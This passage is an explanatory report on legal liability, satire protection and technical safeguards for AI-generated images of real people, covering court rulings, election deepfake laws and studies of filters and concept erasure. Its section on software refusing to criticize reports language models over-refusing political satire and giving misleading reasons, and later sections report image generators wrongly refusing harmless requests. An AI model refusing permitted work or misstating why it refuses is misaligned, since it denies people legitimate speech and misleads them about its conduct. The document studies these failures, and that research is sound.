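In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom began investigating X under the Online Safety Act in January, and the data-protection regulator began investigating X and xAI in February. An investigation doesn't mean either company broke the law.

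The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over defective software. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect if the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

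The directive covers only some of the harm that a generated likeness can cause. It applies to damaged property, lost data and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. A violation of privacy does not qualify on its own. The singer could have a claim if the picture caused a diagnosed illness, but the prime minister's damaged reputation and the basketball star's lost fee would not be enough.

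### Models that nobody can withdraw

Most of these rules are written for companies that can refuse a request or turn off a feature. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded the model. The developer can release a safer version, but users can keep using the old one.

A developer that plans to release a model's weights can prevent harm most easily before release. It can remove sexual material from the training data, test whether the model will produce nude images of real people, and decide whether to publish it. After release, the developer may learn of abuse but have no way to stop it, so it has reason to be more cautious than an operator that can quickly change its filters.

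Even if a developer leaves a singer's face out of the original model, someone else can make an add-on that lets the model depict her. That person chose the singer, supplied her likeness and could have decided not to make the add-on, so they are usually more responsible than the developer. A website that hosts the add-on can also remove it, although copies may remain elsewhere.

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares an open-source model for free may be exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid product can be liable for defects in the whole product, including the model. This division is sensible because the company can add checks that the hobbyist can't enforce on other people's computers.

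### The four grounds and the five pictures

The table assumes that the user makes each picture with a hosted service, by name where the model knows the person.

| Test case | Who chose the content | Who supplied the likeness | Who could prevent harm cheaply | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest picture | User | Developer | User; the operator in obvious cases; the platform after a report | User; the platform after a report |
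| Cartoon | User | Developer | No wrongful harm to prevent | Not applicable |
| Advertisement | Advertiser | Developer | Advertiser | Advertiser |
| Wrong face | The model invented the face; the website presented it as real | Nobody, because it isn't a likeness | Website; the operator, with a warning | Perhaps nobody, though the operator knows that models invent faces |
| Sexualized picture | User | Developer | User and operator; the platform after a report | User; the operator and platform after a complaint |

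The operator bears more responsibility for sexualized pictures than for other kinds. It can refuse them without knowing why the user wants them or how they will be captioned, because its rules already forbid such pictures of anyone who hasn't consented. If it also publishes the picture, as Grok's account did, it can't reasonably call itself a mere host. If the user runs an open-weight model at home, there is no separate operator to share the blame.

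The user bears most of the responsibility for the arrest picture. An operator should still refuse a plain request for a realistic photograph of the prime minister in handcuffs if nothing suggests the request is for satire or fiction. A platform that learns the picture is fake but keeps presenting it as news becomes responsible for the harm that follows.

The advertiser bears nearly all the responsibility for the advertisement, because it knows that the star never agreed and could have contacted the star's agent. Nobody needs to be held responsible for the cartoon, but an operator that refuses to draw it is responsible for refusing.

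The website bears most of the blame for the councillor's portrait, and an operator that gave no warning bears some. The user who made an honest request and didn't publish the result has done nothing wrong.

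## Satire and parody of real people

An operator that refuses to draw the prime minister as a giant baby is blocking satire, but it may help with a hoax if it draws the prime minister in handcuffs. Some generated jokes are harder to tell from hoaxes because they look just like news photographs. Several American states have tried to restrict election hoaxes without banning jokes, and judges have struck down two such laws in California and one in Hawaii.

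The main terms are:

- Satire criticizes people or institutions through humor, irony or exaggeration.
- Parody imitates a recognizable style, work or person for comic effect, as a fake advertisement does.
- Caricature exaggerates a person's features.
- A hoax is a falsehood that its maker wants people to believe.

Satire, parody and caricature often overlap. An image of a prime minister as a giant baby is satire, and it is also a caricature if the artist enlarges the prime minister's ears. Unlike a hoax, none of the three depends on anyone believing that the scene happened.

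The legal test is whether a reasonable viewer would take the picture as a statement of fact, which is also the starting point for a defamation claim. That depends on the picture, the caption, the account that posted it and what its audience knows, not on whether the joke is funny or fair. Intent can affect whether the maker is at fault, but it doesn't change whether a viewer would believe the picture.

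Deadpan satire is the awkward case because it works by briefly fooling people. A reader believes the headline for a second, then notices that it is absurd and laughs, but someone who scrolls on before noticing may miss the joke.

### Hustler v. Falwell

In 1983, the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a parody of advertisements for Campari, an Italian liqueur, in which celebrities talked about their "first time" drinking it. It paired a photograph of Jerry Falwell, a famous preacher and conservative campaigner, with an invented interview in which he recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print at the bottom of the page not to take the parody seriously.

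Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would take the interview as fact, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In 1988, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Political debate has always included cruel attacks on public figures. Cartoonists in particular exploit people's looks and embarrassments, and an early cartoon showed George Washington as an ass.
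2. *Hustler*'s parody was much cruder than the best political cartoons, but no principled standard separates the two.
3. "Outrageous" is too subjective a test, because jurors could use it to punish opinions they dislike.
4. A public figure who sues over such a publication must therefore prove that it contained a false statement of fact, made with actual malice.

Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in Hustler Magazine v. Falwell, a public figure can't recover damages for emotional distress caused by a parody without proving that it made a false statement of fact with actual malice. Falwell could not prove this, since the parody stated no facts about him. The rule protects a cartoon of a prime minister, even a much nastier one than usual. It doesn't protect a fake picture of an arrest that makes a false factual claim. It also doesn't clearly protect a sexualized picture, because laws on intimate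 images depend on consent rather than insult. Celebrities who sue over publicity rights face a different test, based on how far the artist transformed the likeness.

*Hustler*'s readers had bought a magazine known for this sort of thing, and its table of contents listed the page as fiction and parody. People on social media often lack such clues that an image is a parody.

### Satire in European law

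The European Court of Human Rights also gives satire strong protection, but it decides case by case. Its most relevant judgment for generated pictures is *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007). The artist Otto Mühl had made a large picture of public figures in sexual positions, with painted bodies and heads cut from newspaper photographs. A former politician in the picture persuaded the Austrian courts to ban its exhibition. The European court held by four votes to three that the ban violated freedom of expression. It said that satire "naturally aims to provoke and agitate" and that the picture obviously did not portray real events. Realistic faces therefore don't remove this protection if the rest of the scene is plainly invented.

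In *Leroy v. France* (2008), the court ruled against a cartoonist who had drawn the attack on the World Trade Center with a caption that seemed to applaud it. A Basque newspaper published the drawing two days after the attack. The court accepted his €1,500 fine because it read the cartoon as support for terrorism.

Germany's constitution protects art in Article 5(3), and only other constitutional values, such as human dignity, can limit that freedom. Judges assessing satire separate its core message from the exaggerated form the artist has given it, and they judge the form more leniently. Still, in 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a cartoonist's punishment for drawing the Bavarian premier Franz Josef Strauss as a copulating pig, because it considered the cartoon an attack on his dignity. Courts in Hamburg later banned most lines of a crude 2016 television poem about the Turkish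 president. Given these rulings, Falwell would probably have won his case in Germany.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires people who use AI to make a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial, unless they are acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A deep fake must resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic, so a cartoon does not count. If the work is "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional, the user must still disclose that it contains generated material, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A satirical television program could presumably disclose it in the credits.

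This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The rule on satire makes the duty lighter but does not remove it, although commentators sometimes call it an exemption. The rule applies only to images that are "evidently" satirical, so it may not cover a deadpan joke that looks like news until the viewer thinks about it.

### Three American election laws

Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that the United States has no federal rules on AI in elections and that the states haven't reached a consensus. Much of the litigation began with a video that Christopher Kohls, who makes political comedy as "Mr Reagan", posted in July 2024. It was a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was parody, and California's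 governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say on their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), that they sued minutes after Newsom signed two new laws that September.

Minnesota already had a law on election deepfakes, and Hawaii passed one in 2024 too.

| | Minnesota | California (AB 2839) | Hawaii (Act 191) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe | Fakes that seem authentic and are likely to harm a candidate or confidence in the result | Believable fakes for or against a candidate or ballot measure |
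| State of mind | Knew or should have known it was fake, and meant to hurt a candidate or affect the result | Varies by provision | Reckless about harming a candidate or changing votes |
| Parody | No exception, but the law doesn't reach labeled parody | Allowed with a prescribed label | Allowed with a prescribed label |
| Enforcement | Criminal penalties; state and local candidates lose their office | Lawsuits, even by people who merely received the fake | Criminal penalties, fines and lawsuits |
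| Status | In force while litigation continues | Struck down in August 2025 | Struck down in January 2026 |

The judges in California and Hawaii applied strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict political speech because of its content. Such a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Both judges agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) mentions 2024 robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay home.

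The laws failed because the states had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. California could have relied on defamation law, fact-checking and public education, or limited its ban to things like false voting dates. It also let almost anyone sue, even people the fake had not harmed. And its law punished fakes that hurt candidates but not fakes that flattered them, which the judge considered viewpoint discrimination.

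As written, Hawaii's law covered flattering fakes too. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that nobody sues over a fake that wins them votes. In practice, such a law applies mostly to criticism, and satire is usually critical. The state's lawyers also conceded that the law could cover a private message seen by one person.

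The judges may have put too much faith in other remedies. A defamation suit takes years, and a correction may come too late if a hoax appears the night before the vote. The states' expert made the point about speed in both cases. But Hawaii's expert also agreed that better media literacy would help people recognize political deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. The judge replied that the First Amendment doesn't let a state give up free speech to save effort.

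### Does a label kill the joke?

Both states argued that satirists could simply add a label. The California judge answered that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke", and the Hawaii judge quoted him with approval. Their argument has three steps:

1. Parody depends on closeness to the original, and a compulsory announcement that the scene is fake changes its message and effect.
2. A state that makes people add words to non-commercial speech is regulating its content, so strict scrutiny applies.
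3. The state must therefore prove that nothing milder would work, and neither state did.

Hawaii required the disclaimer on a picture to state that the image was manipulated and that the events never happened, in letters at least as large as the largest text in the picture. Anyone who edited an existing picture also had to cite the original. Dawn O'Brien, one of the plaintiffs, wanted to post a generated picture of Hawaii's governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Her disclaimer would have had to be at least as large as the writing on the sign. Kohls's lawyers say California's label would not have fit on his videos.

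The argument that labels ruin jokes is weaker against small labels. *Hustler* printed one and Kohls added one, so neither thought that every label does. The judges rejected a compulsory and very conspicuous label. A law requiring a small one would probably still face strict scrutiny, but a state would have a better chance of defending it.

Minnesota's election deepfake law did not cover Kohls because he had voluntarily labeled his video as parody. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints much of the ruling by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighboring states. The law applies only to believable deepfakes, and the court held that a video marked as parody isn't believable, so Kohls was not at risk and could not sue. His fellow plaintiff Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for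 the law, had shared Musk's unlabeled post. The court found that she could sue but refused to suspend the law for her because she had waited 16 months to do so.

The Eighth Circuit did not decide whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. It later declined to rehear the case, which is now on hold for possible coordination with a separate suit by X, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025) reports that a judge denied X an early win in that suit in December 2025 because the company had not shown that the law could harm it.

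California appealed in September 2025. The arguments from the March 2026 brief that Kohls's lawyers describe concern the state's other law, AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove deceptive fakes of candidates when users reported them. The judge had blocked that law because it conflicted with Section 230, so the appeals court might rule on it without addressing labels for satire.

### What viewers believe

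Satire fools some people. In *Too many people think satirical news is real*, Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019) repeatedly surveyed more than 800 Americans about false stories that had spread widely online. Twenty-three came from The Babylon Bee, a satirical site that later sued California and Hawaii. For eight of these, at least 15% of Republicans said the story was definitely true. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe stories from The Onion, and almost one in eight Democrats was certain that an invented quotation from a Trump adviser was real. The surveys tested written claims, without the funny pictures or familiar logos that could have shown respondents the stories were satire.

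People aren't very good at recognizing generated pictures either. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025) reports on an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers, in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and got 62% right. Guessing would have gotten about 50% right. The quiz covered many kinds of pictures, not politicians in particular.

For politicians, the best comparison involves video. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed fabricated scandals to more than 5,000 Americans. Up to half believed the fake videos, but about as many believed the same scandals when presented as text or audio. This supports the argument by the plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii that deepfakes are no more dangerous than written falsehoods, though it doesn't mean they are harmless.

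A label's effect depends on its wording. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues added various labels to misleading generated images (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). Every label reduced belief in the false claims, but labels that identified the picture only as AI-generated did little to change whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with the post.

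Warnings don't always remove a fake video's influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most still relied on the video when judging guilt, even after a specific warning that it was fake. The researchers acknowledge that their framing of the task may partly explain this.

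A label that says "satire" may work better than one that says "AI". Garrett and Poulsen (2019), in *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods*, compared several warnings on false political posts in an experiment with 218 people. A warning that the publisher described itself as a source of humor was more effective than the others, including those from fact-checkers. That makes sense, because a "made with AI" label describes how a picture was produced but not whether viewers should believe it. The disclaimers in California and Hawaii also focused on digital manipulation. None of these experiments tested an AI-generated joke about a politician with and without a satire label, so they are only indirect evidence for lawmakers.

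### When software refuses to criticize

Laws can hinder satire, and so can models that refuse to write or draw it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined such refusals in July, but only for text. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked ten language models from six companies for protest flyers, satirical limericks, political opinions, and arguments or limericks about violence.

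The board chose five countries that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It sent the requests from Australia in March 2026 and collected 13,524 responses. The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries, and 14% of those about the others. They refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups.

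Some of the models' explanations were misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make flyers against Xi Jinping on the grounds that it could not criticize any political leader, but it made one against Donald Trump every time. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, though the request did not come from Thailand.

The study can't show why this happens. Developers may have restricted criticism deliberately, or the models may have learned caution from their training data. With only five places in each group, something other than speech laws could explain part of the gap. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.

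These percentages don't directly measure how often an image generator would refuse the cartoon. But OpenAI's image service uses language models to screen requests, and a similar bias in those models could make it easier to mock a British prime minister than a Thai king. Researchers could test this by requesting the same giant baby cartoon several times, each with the face of a leader from a different country.

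### A joke that loses its caption

Suppose a comedian posts the arrest picture under the caption "PARODY: Prime minister finally held to account". Someone reposts the picture without the caption, and thousands of people believe it is real.

Much the same happened with Kohls's video. His own post was labeled, but Musk's and Franson's were not. The Eighth Circuit treated these as different cases even though the video was identical, which seems right because each post is a separate statement to a separate audience. The person who removed the caption therefore spread a hoax, even though the comedian had told a joke. If that person removed it deliberately, they should be treated like someone who made the fake to deceive. People who later share the picture in good faith are much less to blame, though Minnesota's law could apply to them if they meant to influence an election and should have known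 the picture was fake.

The comedian bears some responsibility, because captions often get lost. Putting the joke in the picture would be safer, for example by showing the police leading the prime minister into an enormous playpen. That detail stays in the image however often people repost it and, unlike a disclaimer, makes the joke better. This is good advice, but a law requiring it would make judges decide how obvious a joke must be.

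### A politician who calls it humor

Suppose the leader of the opposition posts two generated pictures. One shows the prime minister as a giant baby. The other looks like a photograph of the prime minister asleep at a war memorial, which never happened. When journalists ask about the pictures, the leader says both were jokes.

The baby image is satire no matter who posts it, because politicians have as much right to mock each other as comedians do. The memorial picture is a false statement of fact. Nothing in it signals a joke, and an explanation given to journalists afterward doesn't reach most of the people who saw the post. A court should ask what those viewers would reasonably have understood at the time.

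The White House used a similar defense in January 2026, after it posted the altered photograph in which Nekima Levy Armstrong appeared to sob. A spokesman responded that "the memes will continue". But the picture had no punchline, visible exaggeration or satirical setting. In the similar case of Ron Sommer's stretched photograph, the German Constitutional Court refused to let even a satirical setting excuse a change that readers could not see.

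Politicians also gain more than comedians do from being believed, because a comedian's joke fails if the audience takes it literally, while a candidate may win votes from the people who were fooled and keep the approval of those who weren't. That is a reason to be skeptical when a candidate claims to have been joking, but not to punish candidates for obvious jokes. The distinction matters especially under Minnesota's law, because a state or local candidate who breaks it forfeits the nomination or office, and a mistaken verdict would overturn the voters' choice.

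## Which safeguards stop harmful images and leave satire alone

An image generator that refused every request about a politician would never produce the arrest picture, but it would never produce the cartoon either. Judging a safeguard therefore takes two measures:

- the catch rate, which is the share of harmful images or requests that it stops;
- the wrongful refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses.

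An example with invented numbers shows why it matters both how many abusive requests a filter catches and how many other requests it wrongly refuses. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests naming politicians, and 2% of them are abusive. Its filter catches 96% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the others.

abusive requests stopped = 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.96 = 19,200

legitimate requests refused = 1,000,000 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 49,000

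share of refusals that are wrong = 49,000 ÷ (19,200 + 49,000) ≈ 72%

The filter judges most requests correctly, but most of its refusals are wrong because legitimate requests outnumber abusive ones by 49 to 1. If raising the catch rate to 99% also raised the wrongful refusal rate to 6%, the filter would stop 600 more abusive requests but refuse 9,800 more legitimate ones. That might be worth it to prevent sexualized pictures, but probably not to prevent mildly misleading ones.

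### How often generators refuse harmless requests

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, measured wrongful refusals with 1,800 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as one about setting off fireworks in the video game Minecraft. They also wrote harmful counterparts. The average refusal rates were:

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|
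| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL·E 3, developer access | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |

Systems that were safer on harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But the developer version of DALL·E 3 was both safer and less likely to refuse harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro, so a better filter can sometimes reduce both kinds of mistake.

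These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers kept prompts that another model tended to refuse. The benchmark also has no category for satire or public figures.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of prompts about social groups, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 repeatedly refused even neutral prompts, including one about the social environment for women in Bangladesh.

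Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested image editors by pairing each of 660 pictures, half of them harmful, with nine instructions. The instructions were to make a neutral change, such as adjusting the brightness, to hide harmful details, or to add or emphasize harmful content. Google's Gemini refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions and 14.0% of the legitimate edits, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini refused 81.6% and 11.5%. Both refused about a fifth of requests to make a harmful picture safer.

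On 200 everyday photographs, wrongful refusals were rarer. The table applies those results to the imagined million requests, still assuming that 2% are abusive.

| | Catch rate | Wrongful refusal rate | Abusive requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 88.8% | 3.6% | 17,760 | 35,280 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | 68.5% | 0.7% | 13,700 | 6,860 |

Gemini would stop about 4,000 more abusive requests but refuse about 28,000 more legitimate ones, or seven for each additional abusive request stopped. The photographs were unrelated to politics, so the real numbers for politicians could be quite different.

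### Keeping a person out of the model

A developer can delete pictures of public figures from the training data or leave their names out of the captions. The models that Verma and colleagues studied needed hundreds of captioned pictures to learn most faces, so a developer might not have to find every picture. But no one seems to have published a test of this on a large commercial generator.

Even if it works, the method is crude. A model that never learned the prime minister's face can't draw the cartoon from a name, and it may invent a face, as it does for the councillor. Someone who wants the arrest picture can still make it by uploading a photograph.

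Concept erasure tries to remove a person, style or object from a model after training. Many methods edit the tables of numbers through which words influence the picture. They look for a new table W′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

|W′t − Wa|² + |W′k − Wk|²

Here W is the original table, and t, a and k are lists of numbers that represent words. The list t stands for the name to erase, a for a substitute such as "a man", and k for something the model should still draw correctly. The first term makes the erased name act like the substitute, and the second reduces damage to everything else.

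Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, allow only edits that rotate the table's columns together, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. They used a variant of this method to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 4.3 seconds. Face recognition software then checked 500 pictures of the erased celebrities and 500 of other celebrities:

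| Method | Erased celebrities still recognized | Other celebrities still recognized |
|---|---:|---:|
| No erasure | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal erasure | 3.4% | 94.4% |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| RECE | 0.0% | 21.8% |

RECE appeared to erase the targeted celebrities perfectly, but it also made most other celebrities unrecognizable. Faces have a lot in common, so removing one can alter others. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) found that erasing Bruce Lee also changed the model's pictures of Tom Cruise, though the paper's new method more than halved the change. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), which includes celebrities among its 33 targets, found that no method was best on every criterion.

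Erasure may also hide a person rather than remove them. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most methods redirect the name but leave the model able to produce the face. Its most thorough test of this used Van Gogh's style. STEREO, an earlier method, reduced recognition of the style to zero for ordinary prompts, but a test that used no text still recovered it in 46% of attempts.

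One method for removing a person's likeness from a model trains it on pairs of pictures, one showing the person and one with the person replaced. Its developers tested it on Taylor Swift, using 50 pairs in which another face replaced hers. Of the seven ways they then tried to recover her likeness, the most successful worked 8% of the time. The result is promising, but it covers only one celebrity and an old model.

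Further training can also undo an erasure by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from the same model and then trained it on pictures of other celebrities. Recognition of the erased people rose from 14% to 95% with the method ESD and from 4% to 39% with MACE, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% with UCE. However, UCE left 58.7% of pictures recognizable in Sun and colleagues' test, so its success apparently depends a lot on how researchers set it up.

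Research on memorized photographs gives another reason for caution. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reported that removing about 1% of the parameters in certain layers could greatly reduce copying. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) found that this mostly hides the photographs. One removal method cut the share of memorized photographs that the model could reproduce from 98% to 20%, and another cut it to zero. When the researchers searched for other inputs, the shares rose to 99% and 72%, respectively.

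The parameters linked to a photograph also varied with the input that produced it, which suggests that memorization isn't confined to a few parameters. Retraining the whole model against many such inputs reduced the share to 2%. These results show that testing erasure with only the original prompt isn't enough, but they concern copies of particular photographs and don't prove that a person's likeness is spread as widely across the model.

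Erasing a politician from an image generator, if it works, prevents satirical cartoons of them as well as fake pictures of their arrest. Erasing nudity makes more sense because it can prevent many sexualized pictures without removing anyone's face. It would not prevent a picture of a clothed singer in a suggestive pose.

### Checking names, faces and finished pictures

Name filters are simple and can be very effective at blocking the requests they target. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on celebrities, fictional characters and logos. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity, although the study doesn't show whether they used a list of names or some other check. The other eight closed models were much less strict.

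Hoag and colleagues also tested prompts that described celebrities without naming them. On average, the fourteen models refused 4% to 6% of these prompts, depending on the type of description. But only 7% to 8% led to a picture in which software found a recognizable person, character or logo. Many descriptions were vague, such as a tall, lean actor with blue eyes and a strong jaw, so more distinctive ones might have produced recognizable pictures more often. In a separate test, the software was right only about 68% of the time.

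Google's Nano Banana apparently refused 39% of the short descriptions, none of which named anyone. Its error messages didn't give a reason, so the researchers had to infer that it had refused.

A filter that blocks every prompt containing the prime minister's name also wrongly refuses every cartoon requested by name. It still doesn't catch users who upload a photograph of the prime minister instead of typing the name.

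An opt-out list can combine names with face embeddings to catch uploaded photographs and finished pictures. This requires storing data about the faces of people who wanted less use of their likeness, and the risk of false matches grows with the list. Assume that a list has 10,000 faces and that each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The chance of wrongly matching an unlisted person is then:

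1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 1%

Out of a million pictures of unlisted people, about 10,000 would wrongly match someone on the opt-out list. No major operator seems to have published either of the two measures for its list. An opt-out that covered only realistic pictures would at least let a politician object to deepfakes without preventing caricature.

Checks on the finished picture can treat the cartoon and the arrest picture differently, but they work best when the harm is visible. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT Image 1 Mini accepted 60.4% of edits to harmless pictures in the sexual category but only 14.8% of edits to harmful ones. In the hateful category, the rates were nearly the same, at 65.9% for harmless pictures and 68.1% for harmful ones. GPT Image 1 Mini also accepted 70.4% of edits to harmful political pictures, while Gemini accepted 34.8%.

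In OpenAI's own tests, its checks did much better, catching at least about nine in ten violating pictures, but those tests combined all kinds of harm. A false political scene is harder to detect than nudity because nothing in the pixels shows that the event never happened. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) reports that commercial generators illustrated, on average, more than 70% of plainly stated false claims.

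A service asked for a picture of the prime minister being arrested could search the news to see whether the arrest happened. That would help with obvious hoaxes, but the user might want the picture for a film poster, and the service can't see a caption that someone adds later.

### Marking and removing pictures

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels that software can read but people can't see. Google's version, described in *SynthID-Image* (2025), uses one program to add the pattern to a finished picture and another to detect it. Signed metadata is information about a picture's origin, stored in the image file with a cryptographic signature that reveals changes. The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA.

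According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Google's watermark survives common edits more than 99% of the time, but no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the model. Metadata is easier to lose because social networks routinely strip it from uploaded pictures.

A missing signature therefore proves little. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people would have to treat unsigned pictures as suspicious, which makes sense only if cameras and editing programs sign real photographs too. Software can instead look for signs that an image was generated, but *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that some commercial detectors performed poorly on real political deepfakes.

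Watermarks and metadata don't block any images, so they don't cause wrongful refusals. They also don't distinguish satire from a hoax, since the cartoon and the arrest picture would carry the same mark. They mainly help journalists and platforms establish where a picture came from, which is useful in the cases of the arrest picture and the wrong face but does little for the singer.

A visible label can correct a false belief without blocking the picture. The experiments on labels suggest that "satire" may be more informative to viewers than "made with AI". But people can crop out a small label, and a large one can spoil the joke. A label also doesn't give an advertiser the basketball star's permission.

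Removal after notice works with any generator, because the platform acts on the picture. The platform can also consider information that the generator lacked, such as the caption and the complaint. But removal may come too late. The advertisement that allegedly used LeBron James's likeness drew about a million views on X in its first day, so even the 48-hour deadline that federal law sets for intimate images would have been too late to prevent those views.

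Fast removal can also hurt satire, because a politician can report a joke as a hoax and a cautious platform may remove it without much thought. Platforms could reduce this risk by reviewing political pictures more carefully than intimate ones and restoring wrongly removed jokes within hours.

### The safeguards on the five pictures

The table assumes that users request the pictures by name from a hosted service. "Blocked" means that the safeguard works as intended.

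| Safeguard | Arrest picture | Cartoon | Advertisement | Wrong face | Sexualized picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from training data | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Not prevented | Singer's likeness blocked |
| Erasure of the person | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Not prevented | Singer's likeness blocked |
| Name filter | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked only if the name is listed | Blocked |
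| Opt-out list | Blocked if the prime minister opts out | Blocked if the prime minister opts out | Blocked if the star opts out | Blocked if the councillor opts out by name | Blocked if the singer opts out |
| Check of the picture in context | Often blocked | Usually allowed | Usually missed | Usually missed | Usually blocked |
| Watermark or signed metadata | Helps expose the hoax | Allowed | Shows origin, not consent | Helps expose the error | Little help |
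| Visible label | Corrects the false belief | Allowed, but may spoil the joke | May prevent confusion, but gives no consent | Corrects the error | Little help |
| Removal after notice | Limits the spread | At risk from false reports | Removed after a complaint | Removed after a complaint | Limits the spread |

No safeguard handles all five pictures. Checking each picture in context is the best way to block the arrest picture and the sexualized picture while allowing the cartoon. Judging the advertisement and the wrong face depends mostly on facts the generator doesn't have, namely whether the star agreed and what the councillor looks like.

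### A rule based on evident caricature

One proposal would use context checks to enforce this rule:

1. Refuse every sexualized depiction of a real person, in any style.
2. Allow evident caricature.
3. Refuse photorealistic pictures of real people in invented events.

The rule gives the right result for the sexualized picture, the cartoon and the arrest picture. But the ban on invented events is far too broad, because nearly every generated photograph of a real person shows something that never happened. Read literally, it would forbid a picture of the prime minister waving in a park. A better rule would ban a picture of an invented event only if viewers would probably believe the event happened and that belief could cause serious harm.

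The broad rule, for example, would refuse a realistic version of Dawn O'Brien's idea for a picture of Hawaii's governor holding a sign against satire labels. The narrower rule should allow it, since little harm would follow if someone thought the governor had really held the sign.

"Evident caricature" should also mean that viewers can see that the scene is invented, whether the picture looks like a drawing or a photograph. A photorealistic picture of police leading the prime minister into a giant playpen is obviously a joke. But a plain courtroom sketch of the prime minister on trial may fool people, because newspapers publish real sketches from courts that ban cameras.

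Even the narrower rule would block some lawful satire. A comedian may want a completely realistic picture of the prime minister in handcuffs, with the joke in the caption. The picture may later circulate without that caption, so under this rule the service would refuse to make it.

To see how much this could matter, return to the 980,000 legitimate requests and assume that 3% are for realistic satire of this kind. Assume also that the service wrongly refuses only 1% of the rest:

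realistic satire refused = 980,000 × 0.03 = 29,400

other legitimate requests refused = 950,600 × 0.01 = 9,506

The total of 38,906 is lower than the original filter's 49,000, but three-quarters of the refusals now affect a single kind of joke. A more accurate classifier would still refuse these pictures, because the rule forbids them.

Official statistics might not show how much lawful satire the safeguards block. A refusal counts as wrongful only if the developer's own policy allows the request, so a developer that bans realistic satire can report fewer wrongful refusals while blocking more lawful speech. Developers should separately count the lawful requests that their policies forbid.

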